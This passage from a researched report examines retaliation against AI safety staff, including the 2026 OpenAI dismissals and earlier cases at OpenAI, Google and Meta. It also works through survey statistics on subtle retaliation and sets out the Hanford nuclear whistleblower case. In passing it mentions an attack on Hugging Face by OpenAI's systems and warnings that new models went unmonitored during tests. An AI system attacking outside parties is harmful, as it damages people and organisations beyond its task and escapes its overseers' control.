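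The team found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in which someone had switched on disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its model designs. They deny being The Information's source and say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would someone who dislikes leaving private conversations on a phone. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what they contained. If OpenAI has a rule against discussing work in disappearing messages, the three researchers could have broken it without leaking anything. It would then matter most whether OpenAI also dismisses people who break that rule when they talk to recruiters or investors.

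OpenAI had some reason to fear espionage. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came only weeks after the arrest of a Saudi engineer at the company, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met. A company with that fear may punish anyone's careless handling of secrets more harshly than before. It may also become suspicious of staff who regularly talk to outsiders, which some OpenAI safety researchers did as part of their jobs.

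#### What OpenAI told each of them

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property.

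Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a reason with no obvious connection to outside researchers. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. If so, the support system should still have her request.

OpenAI's public explanation is more general. It said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published their letter a week later, it told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said this was the result of "a thorough investigation". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out",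 and a research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has not published the specific violations.

OpenAI's public and private explanations seem to differ. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to the three employees' communication with METR, whereas Korbak says this communication was the only reason he heard. Both accounts can be accurate, although OpenAI's leaves out the part that looks worst for the company. OpenAI told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the mishandling went *beyond* the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the complaint.

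The different reasons given to the three also fit OpenAI's version, since each person could have broken a different rule. It is harder to explain why the company gave those reasons only orally, if it did. A written reason commits an employer to a version of events that a court can later check. But lawyers often advise employers to say as little as possible to someone who might sue, so silence is common after both fair and unfair dismissals. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, but predicted that it would not because, in Balesni's view, the firing was "pretextual".

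#### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Much depends on who decides what counts as sensitive. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them, so he did share materials, and he made some of the judgements about what to remove himself. OpenAI could honestly have judged differently. The problem is greater for Korbak, because nobody can help auditors investigate a cyberattack without discussing things that a company would rather keep private. If OpenAI gave him a clear list of what he could say to METR and he ignored it, he was dismissed for an ordinary reason. But OpenAI could present almost any conversation as a violation afterwards if it never told him what he could say.

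Comparing Wang with other employees would help more than further statements from either side. Her support for a slowdown cannot easily explain her dismissal by itself, because so many people in the industry shared it. There may be better comparisons inside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

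Those two raised a concern that embarrassed the company far more than anything the three are known to have said. OpenAI's claim that it doesn't punish people for raising concerns is more believable if they kept their posts and usual work, and much less believable if they lost projects or staff in the months that followed. Constantin's article does not name them or describe what happened to them afterwards.

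It would also help to compare the dismissals with how OpenAI treated people who mishandled information but never campaigned for anything. Its security team presumably has a list of past violations and penalties. If product employees got a warning for keeping access to a mailbox or using disappearing messages, the dismissals look like punishment for something else. If OpenAI dismissed them too, it has a good defense against the claim that the violations were a pretext.

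For now, the leak investigation gives OpenAI a plausible innocent motive that existed before the three researchers went public. Their account is also plausible, because the company was investigating people whose work involved the outside contact it had come to distrust. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by disclosing the rules and the violations to somebody independent. Neither the public statements nor the researchers' posts disclose them.

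#### Rumours and questions from Congress

The four-page letter refers to "various versions of events circulating" among OpenAI's staff, and Wang wrote that people were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Such rumours are social retaliation if a manager starts them because of the person's concerns. But colleagues will also speculate on their own when three people disappear from work in one day and the company doesn't explain why. Nobody has published any of the rumours or said who started them.

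The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. That would sideline the remaining staff who deal with auditors, since they have little influence if the auditors can see nothing. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Whether OpenAI reduces METR's access can be checked by comparing what METR could see before October with what it can see in 2027.

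On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anybody else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. As Constantin reports it, that question covers only firings, so OpenAI could truthfully answer no even if it had moved critics to other work. They set a deadline of 13 November for a reply, but none has become public.

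### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, and a second researcher for allegedly leaking information. The Information first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment.

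He gave a longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. Leaders told him they were unhappy about this, and HR gave him a formal warning. When the company later fired him, he said, it told him the memo was why it was firing him over the document instead of giving him another warning.

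OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. His account and OpenAI's are hard to reconcile. If he remembers that conversation correctly, the company itself linked the punishment to the concern, which almost never happens in such cases. But he is the only public source for the conversation. The warning is easier to check, because a formal warning normally leaves a document with a date and a reason.

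A warning of this kind is subtle retaliation if the company issued it because of the memo. The employee loses no pay or compute, and few colleagues will hear of it, but the company can treat his next mistake as a second offence. Ruth's poor rating had a similar effect, since each later decision could rely on the one before. A company might also have a sound reason for such a warning, for example if the memo contained secrets or he insulted colleagues in it.

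Aschenbrenner's case clearly resembles those of October 2026. OpenAI accused him of passing information to outside researchers, and he replied that nothing in the document was sensitive. The similarity may be evidence that the company uses its confidentiality rules against safety staff it wants to remove. It could equally show that OpenAI has applied one strict rule for more than two years, which would support its defence. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing how OpenAI has treated other staff.

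OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, early in 2026. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The radio station KFGO, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

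The timing of her dismissal establishes little by itself. OpenAI dismissed her after she objected to the product, but executives often object to products, and a colleague may really have complained about her. An investigator would want to know when the colleague complained, whether anyone encouraged him to, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints against executives who had supported the product. A genuine complaint would not rule out retaliation, because the company might have given another executive a lesser penalty.

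### Blocked papers, locked accounts and bad reviews

The best-known older case is from 2020, when Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an email to an internal group criticising how Google treated women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

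Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had not given reviewers the required two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers with a day's notice or less. If they were right, Google enforced a rule against Gebru that it seldom enforced against others. That would weaken the claim that the company was just following procedure, though it wouldn't prove that the paper's criticism was the reason, because she had also angered managers with her email. The OpenAI cases still lack this kind of comparison. Gebru's dispute with Google was mainly about whether its actions amounted to retaliation, rather than what had happened, because the main emails leaked within days.

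Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her about five weeks later. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

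Google may have had a legitimate interest in stopping those transfers. Still, Mitchell's case shows a practical problem for an employee who suspects subtle retaliation, because the proof is usually in records that the company holds. Copying them may break a security rule and give the company an independent reason to dismiss her, but if she doesn't copy them, she may lose access to them when she needs them.

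Worsening performance reviews are central to Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta, which develops AI models and owns WhatsApp. Baig worked on WhatsApp's security and sued in September 2025. His concern was user data, not AI. He says that he told managers in 2022 that about 1,500 engineers could access users' personal information without proper controls, and that a supervisor began criticising his performance within days. According to his suit, he then received poor reviews. Meta dismissed him for poor performance in February 2025.

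Meta described Baig's suit as a familiar tactic in which someone dismissed for poor performance goes public with distorted claims. It said that senior engineers had independently judged his work below expectations, and that the US labour department had dismissed his earlier complaint. Of all the accounts here, Baig's comes closest to subtle retaliation, because he alleges more than two years of smaller harms before he lost his job. His account is also unusually easy to test. A sharp fall in his ratings soon after his first report would support him, especially if different managers had previously praised the same kind of work, while similar criticism from before the report would support Meta.

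### People who left without alleging reprisal

Many safety staff have left AI companies with public warnings. Kokotajlo gave Fortune a count of departures from OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of retaliation because it may include people who felt ignored, disagreed with the company's direction or had better offers.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic researching safeguards against misuse of its models, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter. He warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at the company and in society. He was criticizing pressure on everyone at Anthropic, and did not say that the company had punished him for anything.

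Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, also resigned. NPR reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems contributed to his decision, and that his warnings about the technology caught the attention of lawmakers. The report contains no evidence that Anthropic treated him worse because of his views, so it doesn't support counting his resignation as a case of retaliation.

The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. She is not known to have alleged retaliation, nor are Tworek and the other researchers who left that winter as the company moved resources to ChatGPT.

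Someone who resigns may also keep quiet about real retaliation, out of loyalty to former colleagues or because a public accusation could put off the next employer. Silence is therefore weak evidence that no retaliation occurred, but it is a good reason not to list these people as victims.

### Why people who stayed are missing

Everyone discussed in this section has left the company in question. This is mostly because cases are more likely to become public when someone has left. A dismissal happens on a known date, and a journalist can easily confirm it. The former employee has also already lost the job that speaking out would have endangered. If an employee kept her title and salary but lost her compute, a journalist would need compute allocation records to report it, and she would risk her job by providing them.

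Public accounts can make dismissals look like a much larger share of retaliation than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies retaliate against 50 employees, dismissing 5 and sidelining 45. If three of the dismissed employees and one of the sidelined employees tell their stories, three quarters of the public cases are dismissals, although dismissals were only a tenth of the retaliation.

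Some people who were sidelined eventually leave, and the public sees an ordinary resignation. Others sign agreements that prevent them from talking. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". That may be true, but the press reports of her posts don't name the earlier people or give details. Public cases may also come disproportionately from people with the means to fight, such as Kim, who was running a think tank when he sued.

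Other distortions make companies look worse than they are. Someone dismissed for real misconduct has a reason to blame the dismissal on a concern they raised earlier, and may sincerely believe that was the cause. The company often can't respond in full, because the details would expose a colleague's complaint or its own secrets. Newspapers also rarely report cases in which a manager listened, delayed a launch and thanked the employee. The public accounts therefore can't show how often AI companies retaliate, or whether the company with the most accusations retaliates most.

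The table covers the people who left and what each of them alleges.

| Person and company | Means alleged | Company's reply | State of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim, xAI | Overruled on safeguards; dismissed before a safety presentation | No immediate comment | Allegations in a lawsuit; no known ruling |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Dismissed on a pretext, with reasons given only orally; rumours afterwards | Repeated violations of rules on sensitive information; no retaliation | Letter and posts by the three; OpenAI has not published the violations |
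| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Formal warning after a security memo, then dismissal | The concerns he raised did not lead to his departure | His own account; the warning should exist in writing |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | No reprisal claim reported; dismissed after opposing erotica in ChatGPT | Sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies | Sequence of events only |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Paper blocked; immediate exit | She resigned; the paper was late and incomplete | Leaked emails; colleagues' evidence of uneven rules |
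| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Account locked for about five weeks, then dismissal | She moved confidential files outside the company | Both sides agree that she searched her emails; motive disputed |
| Attaullah Baig, Meta | Worsening reviews, then dismissal | Poor performance | Allegations in a lawsuit; dated reviews should exist |
| Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | None known | None needed | No evidence of reprisal |

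## How common is subtle retaliation compared with dismissal?

Most of the people who have publicly accused an AI company of retaliation lost their jobs. In ordinary workplaces, subtler retaliation is probably more common than dismissal. Employees who report wrongdoing often say that a manager shut them out of decisions or that colleagues avoided them. Nobody knows the exact ratio, because the largest surveys sample people who still have a job, while the studies that find frequent dismissals sample people already known as whistleblowers.

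### What American reporters said in 2009

The Ethics Resource Center, a US nonprofit that is now the research arm of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, began surveying American employees about workplace misconduct in 1994. According to its *Blowing the Whistle on Workplace Misconduct* (2010), 63 per cent of those who saw misconduct in 2009 reported it, and 15 per cent of these reporters perceived retaliation. Those who did also said what form it took, and many named several forms.

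The published figure for each form of retaliation is a share of the 15 per cent, which makes the numbers look alarming. Multiplying each figure by 0.15 gives the share of all reporters.

| What reporters said happened | Share of those who perceived retaliation | Share of all reporters |
|---|---|---|
| A manager excluded them from decisions and work activity | 62% | 9.3% |
| Colleagues gave them the cold shoulder | 60% | 9.0% |
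| A manager verbally abused them | 55% | 8.3% |
| They almost lost their job | 48% | 7.2% |
| They got no promotion or raise | 43% | 6.5% |
| Colleagues verbally abused them | 42% | 6.3% |
| The employer relocated or reassigned them | 27% | 4.1% |
| The employer demoted them | 18% | 2.7% |
| They suffered physical harm to themselves or their property | 4% | 0.6% |

Exclusion by a manager was the most common form of retaliation, but fewer than one in ten employees who reported misconduct experienced it. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2014) found that 49 per cent of employees saw misconduct in 2009, which means that about 31 per cent of all employees reported misconduct, fewer than 5 per cent perceived retaliation and just under 3 per cent said that a manager had excluded them.

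The list has an entry for people who almost lost their job but none for people who did lose it, so it can't directly show whether exclusion is more common than dismissal. The survey could hardly have counted dismissals anyway, because in both 2013 and 2023 the organisers accepted only people who worked at least 20 hours a week for their main employer. An employee who lost her job in May for reporting something and was still looking for work in October could not take part. If she had found a new job, she could take part but would probably describe her new workplace.

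By a rough calculation, missing dismissals would change the ranking only if employers had dismissed more than about one reporter in twelve. Suppose that *D* out of every 1,000 reporters lost their jobs and dropped out of the survey, and that managers excluded 9.3 per cent of the rest. The number excluded is then 0.093 × (1,000 − *D*), and dismissals outnumber exclusions only if *D* is greater than about 85. The threshold would be higher if managers had shut some of the dismissed reporters out of meetings first, as seems likely.

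The same calculation for reassignment gives a much lower threshold of about 39 dismissals per 1,000 people who report misconduct, which is a more plausible dismissal rate. The 2009 figures therefore support the claim that exclusion is more common than dismissal, but they do not show whether reassignment is too.

### Perceived and established retaliation

These figures all depend on what employees believed. Nobody asked the employers for their side or looked at the records. The Ethics Resource Center said of its 2011 results, in a passage quoted by IR Magazine, that it also counted an "errant perception", such as missing a promotion that the employee would not have received anyway. If Ruth's company had taken her compute for an innocent reason, she might still have reported retaliation, and the survey would have counted her.

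Surveys are also likely to miss real cases, especially of subtle retaliation. An employee who never learns that a manager left her off an invitation list cannot report it, nor can someone who accepts a false explanation for a lost budget. A survey will probably detect insults better than small equity grants. Researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether false alarms outnumber missed cases.

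The surveys also have no comparison group, because the question about retaliation only applies to people who reported something. Many employees who keep quiet also miss promotions, move to other teams or are left out of decisions. If 5 per cent of employees who reported nothing also felt excluded by a manager, a rate of 9.3 per cent among those who did report would suggest that reporting added about four percentage points. Without that baseline, the surveys can't separate the effect of reporting from ordinary setbacks at work.

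### Why the rate rose from 15 per cent to 79 per cent

The 2009 rate of 15 per cent looks low beside later results. IR Magazine gives rates of 12 per cent for 2007 and 22 per cent for 2011. The 2011 survey covered nearly 4,700 employees, according to O'Neill and Jones's *Increasing Levels of Workplace Retaliation Reported in National Survey*. In 2013, the rate was 21 per cent among 6,420 employees of for-profit companies. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reported a rate of 44 per cent, from a survey of more than 5,000 people in December 2017. The announcement of this result said that retaliation had doubled in two years, although the earlier figure it used came from 2013.

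The next American figure, published in 2021, was 79 per cent, more than six times the 2007 figure. The two may not be comparable. Skip Lowney, a senior researcher at the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, said in *Spotlight on ECI Research* that its survey had asked the question differently that year. He also thought that employees had become more aware of retaliation and no longer accepted behaviour they would have tolerated five years earlier, which would raise the reported rate even if managers' conduct had not changed.

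The newer surveys give people more opportunities to report retaliation. The rate in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) combines answers about 26 specific kinds of misconduct, and includes people who perceived retaliation after only some of their reports. If each report carried a 15 per cent risk of retaliation, independently of the others, someone who reported *k* kinds of misconduct would have a 1 − 0.85^*k* chance of suffering retaliation at least once. That comes to 15 per cent for one kind, 39 per cent for three and 48 per cent for four, even if employers respond to each report in the same way. Real risks are not independent, since a vindictive manager is likely to retaliate every time, so the true effect would be smaller.

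The survey was also moving from landline telephones to the internet, and by 2013 about three quarters of respondents answered online. The organisers weighted the two groups equally because their results tended to differ. They had done the same in 2011, so the rise from 15 to 22 per cent may partly reflect the move online. People may disclose more online than to an interviewer, or online panels may attract people with more complaints. By 2023 everyone answered through an online panel.

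The clearest evidence that the method matters is that two reports give different figures for the same year. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI 2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) puts the American retaliation rate for 2020 at 71 per cent and the median for the ten countries surveyed that year at 46 per cent. The 2021 report had put them at 79 and 61 per cent, based on the same employees' answers. Whatever the reason for the revision, it lowered the international median by 15 points, about as much as the entire American rate in 2009.

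Changes in method probably don't explain the whole increase. Lowney's remark about the question concerned the 2021 report, so it doesn't explain why the rate doubled between 2013 and 2017. India's rate was 74 per cent in both the 2018 and 2023 publications, which suggests that the new questions don't raise the rate everywhere. Some of the increase may be real, but the series is not good evidence that American employers became several times more likely to retaliate.

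The most recent results are lower. The American rate was 53 per cent in the survey run from August 2022 to January 2023. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives 49 per cent for 2023, from more than 2,800 employees of for-profit companies. The global figure for 2023, from 75,495 respondents, is again 46 per cent. This is the median of the 42 countries' rates, not the share of all the world's reporters. Individual countries ranged from 30 per cent in Brazil to 74 per cent in India.

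Exclusion was the most commonly perceived form of retaliation in the 2023 report, as it had been in 2009, but its rate has been less stable than its ranking. If 62 per cent of the Americans who perceived retaliation in 2023 had also suffered exclusion, that would be about 30 per cent of all reporters, more than three times the 2009 figure. There is good reason to believe that exclusion is a common form of retaliation, but much less reason to trust any particular percentage.

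### Formal and informal repercussions in Australia and New Zealand

The second large study, by Brown, had 17,778 respondents in 46 organisations, including 5,055 reporters. It counted all repercussions, intended or not. Among reporters, 81.6 per cent had at least one informal repercussion, 48.8 per cent had at least one formal repercussion, and 82.4 per cent had at least one repercussion overall.

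It follows from those three numbers that 48 per cent of reporters had both formal and informal repercussions, 33.6 per cent had only informal ones, and 0.8 per cent had only formal ones. Formal repercussions therefore almost never came without informal ones. The two categories do not match the distinction between dismissal and subtle retaliation, so these figures do not show that subtle retaliation is much more common than dismissal.

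The 81.6 per cent can't be a rate of retaliation, because the informal category includes stress and reduced work performance, which can occur without anyone intending them. The survey's wording also covered stress caused by the wrongdoing itself. Bullying was the most commonly reported wrongdoing, and four fifths of reports included some workplace grievance, so many reporters would have been under stress before they reported anything.

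The formal category has the opposite problem, because every action in it except dismissal can be a means of subtle retaliation. Brown listed dismissal beside disciplinary action, poor appraisals, denied promotions, and reassignment to less desirable duties, which shared an entry with demotion and suspension. These are all employment actions, so they naturally belong in the formal category. Withholding information or resources, the nearest equivalent to cutting a researcher's compute, is harder to classify because a manager can do it without any official decision, yet it changes the person's job. Whichever category it belongs in, the 48.8 per cent is not a dismissal rate, and Brown's finding that employment reprisals were comparatively infrequent also covers more than dismissal.

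A different question, about how people felt others had treated them, allows a better comparison. Of the reporters, 42 per cent said that management or colleagues had treated them badly, while more than half said they had been treated well or no differently. Among managers and compliance staff describing cases they knew of, the figure was 34 per cent. Since 82.4 per cent of reporters had a repercussion, at least two in five seem to have suffered some bad consequence without feeling that anyone had mistreated them.

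In this sample, mistreatment was clearly more common than dismissal. About a quarter of the reporters were describing a previous employer, and the others still worked where they had made their report. At most a quarter can therefore have been dismissed, and probably far fewer, since people leave jobs for many reasons. As 42 per cent reported mistreatment, at least 17 per cent of reporters must have experienced it without being dismissed.

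The sample still excludes reporters whose employers dismissed them, unless they had since joined one of the 46 organisations. Brown also says that the sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the organisations already had a strong interest in whistleblowing. They may treat reporters better than a typical employer. Both problems would make dismissal look rarer than it is, although the second would probably make subtle retaliation look rarer too.

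### Studies in which job loss is common

Studies of known whistleblowers report much harsher treatment. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reported in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999) that 69 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or had to retire, far more than the workplace surveys could suggest. Subtler harm was about as common. Supervisors monitored the work of 68 per cent more closely, 64 per cent received poor performance evaluations, and colleagues criticised or avoided 69 per cent.

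If 69 per cent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs and 68 per cent came under closer monitoring, at least 37 per cent experienced both. Counting each person only by their most serious injury would record this group under job loss and leave out any earlier retaliation. Attaullah Baig, for example, says his reviews at Meta worsened for more than two years before the company dismissed him.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They found that 82 per cent of the named employees who exposed a fraud were fired, quit under duress or said their responsibilities had changed significantly. Someone who kept her salary but lost her team would fall into the last group. Writers often cite the figure as evidence that whistleblowers get fired, but it doesn't show how many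 were dismissed and how many were sidelined.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) counts dismissals separately. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the sources were unclear.

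In a study of 30 famous whistleblowers, 57 to 67 per cent of cases involved retaliation, 27 to 37 per cent harassment and 20 to 30 per cent unjust termination. Between six and nine people therefore lost their jobs unjustly, so dismissal was common, but most of the whistleblowers did not suffer it. The ranges for harassment and termination overlap, so the data can't show which was more frequent. Harassment here means any action meant to cause psychological harm, short of a death threat, so it covers only some of the ways to sideline an employee.

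The choice of sources probably also affects the result. Journalists usually mention a dismissal but may never hear that a manager stopped approving someone's requests for staff. Beri and Baker also sensibly preferred to leave a field empty rather than guess, but subtle retaliation is the kind most likely to be left out as a result. Their finding that whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent is perhaps a better guide to the total damage, since it is well above the share who were unjustly dismissed.

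William De Maria and Cyrelle Jan distinguished overt from subtle reprisals more directly in a 1997 study of whistleblowers in Queensland, Australia. They called reprisals official if the employer used its formal powers, for example to reprimand or transfer someone. Unofficial reprisals included ostracism and abuse at work. About seven in ten of the whistleblowers reported official reprisals, and more than nine in ten reported unofficial ones. Informal harm can therefore be more common even among people who suffered a great deal of formal retaliation. These figures don't compare subtle retaliation with dismissal either, because the official category includes punitive transfers, which can also be subtle retaliation.

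### How the choice of sample produces the disagreement

The studies' dismissal rates differ largely because the studies sampled whistleblowers in different ways. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 10,000 employees report wrongdoing. Their employers leave 8,400 alone, retaliate subtly against 1,400 and dismiss 200. Three research teams then study this same population.

The first team surveys everyone who still has the job they held when they reported. The second asks for volunteers through a whistleblower support group, and hears from one in 200 of those left alone, one in ten of those who suffered subtle retaliation and half of those dismissed. The third uses a list of well-known cases, which includes one in 1,000 of those left alone, one in 100 of those who suffered subtle retaliation and one in ten of those dismissed.

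| Sample | Reporters found | Suffered any retaliation | Lost their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 10,000 | 16% | 2% |
| People still in the same job | 9,800 | 14% | 0% |
| Volunteers from a support group | 282 | 85% | 35% |
| List of well-known cases | 42 | 81% | 48% |

The first team would find no dismissals and the third would find that dismissal affected nearly half of all whistleblowers, though each would have described its own sample correctly. The workplace survey comes closest to the overall rate of retaliation in this example because it misses few employees. It can't measure the rate of dismissal, because those few include everyone who was dismissed.

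Some of the disagreement is probably real, because known whistleblowers behave differently from ordinary reporters. Most reporters tell a manager about a problem, and the matter ends there. In 2009 only 4 per cent of American reporters went outside the company first. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied did so, and at least 83 per cent had gone outside by the end. Rothschild and Miethe found that retaliation was harshest when the wrongdoing was systemic and part of how the organisation made its money. An employer has more reason to get rid of someone who threatens its business than someone who reports a false expense claim.

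Older American figures that the Ethics & Compliance Initiative still cites are consistent with this. Retaliation was experienced by 17 per cent of employees who first told their supervisor, 27 per cent of those who first went to higher management and 40 per cent of those who first used the company hotline. The rate ranged from 12 per cent among people who reported to only one place to 80 per cent among those who reported to six. The 80 per cent figure is close to the rates in the studies of known whistleblowers, although it comes from a general workforce survey.

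Reporting to more places may provoke more retaliation, since each new recipient can embarrass the people responsible. But retaliation also gives people a reason to report elsewhere. An employee whose manager removes her from a project may well approach five other offices, which she would have had no need to do if the manager had listened. The gap between 12 and 80 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much extra risk an employee takes by making a second report.

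### Is there a figure for AI labs?

No known published survey shows how often AI labs retaliate against staff who raise concerns, whether by dismissal or by subtler means. Beri and Baker wrote their study to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI, but the most common industries in their sample were intelligence and energy. The public AI cases can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many employees raised a concern and kept both their job and their influence.

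The general figures may not hold for AI labs. Safety concerns at a lab often involve decisions by senior executives, such as when to launch a model, and Brown found that management treated people who reported wrongdoing worse the more senior the alleged wrongdoers were. This suggests a higher rate of retaliation than in an average workplace. But sought-after researchers can easily find other jobs, so a lab may hesitate to antagonise them. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and it may differ between a famous scientist and an engineer on a testing team.

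The standard questions would also miss much of what matters at a lab. Respondents to the American surveys reach the question about retaliation only if they say they have seen misconduct and reported it. An employee who thinks a launch is too early may regard it as a bad decision, not misconduct, and so never reach that question. If she did, she could report on the 2009 list that a manager had excluded her from decisions, but the list has no entry for losing compute or access to a model. For those, she would have to choose "any other form of retaliation", which a fifth of those who perceived retaliation chose.

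A useful survey of lab employees would begin with facts that do not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers could ask all technical staff whether their compute, headcount and access had changed in the past year, and only later ask whether they had raised a concern. The rate of such changes among staff who had not raised one would provide the missing baseline. The survey would also have to reach former employees, since it would otherwise miss dismissals, which is the main flaw of the workplace surveys.

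Even then, the results for a single lab would be imprecise. If six of 40 employees who had raised concerns lost resources afterwards, the rate would be 15 per cent, but with so few people the margin of error would run from about 7 to 29 per cent. Much more precise results would require several labs to ask the same questions. Staff would also need to trust whoever collected the answers, because in a group of 40 a manager could work out who had replied from a few details about their role and lost projects.

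## What does subtle retaliation do to people and to safety work?

Most public AI cases involve dismissals, so they provide little evidence about the effects of sidelining. A nuclear case is much better documented. In July 2010 the engineering firm URS removed Walter Tamosaitis from a waste treatment project after he raised safety concerns, but kept him on its payroll for three more years. A federal safety board then investigated the project, so the case provides evidence about the safety work as well as about him.

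### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington state made plutonium for American nuclear weapons for over forty years. It stores 53 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which leak. The US Energy Department hired the construction company Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel subcontracted some of the work to URS.

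In *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2014) described the dispute as Tamosaitis alleged it. He led a study that identified 28 technical problems with the plant, and by October 2009 the project had closed all but one. The last was how to keep the waste mixed in certain tanks. Tamosaitis feared that poor mixing would let explosive hydrogen build up and let plutonium clump together, which could start a nuclear chain reaction. He wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem. Bechtel wanted it closed by June because missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk, and it announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 concerns to a project meeting and emailed consultants, hoping they would object too.

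On 1 July, Bechtel's project director wrote to a URS manager about Walt Tamosaitis: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. The director also told an Energy Department official that he was "livid" about the emails Tamosaitis had sent in the previous two days. On 2 July, URS took Tamosaitis's badge and phone and sent him off the site. None of the public AI cases includes evidence this direct.

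URS moved Tamosaitis to a basement office elsewhere, furnished with cardboard boxes and plywood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015). He no longer supervised anyone, after running a $500 million programme and supervising between 15 and 50 people. His lawyer told ExchangeMonitor that he had no meaningful work for 15 months (*Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015). URS offered him other posts, but they required him to move, and the main one was abroad. URS laid him off in October 2013. The trade magazine ENR reported that the company cited "budgetary constraints" and would not release his 26 weeks of severance pay until he signed a waiver of liability.

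The first judge to hear Tamosaitis's lawsuit ruled for URS, reasoning that Bechtel alone was responsible for the removal and that Tamosaitis had kept his bonuses and received other meaningful work. The appeals court disagreed in November 2014. It found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether URS had knowingly carried out Bechtel's retaliation and whether the transfer had made his job worse. Tamosaitis said he had received no annual bonus since the start of 2012, losing between $30,000 and $100,000 a year.

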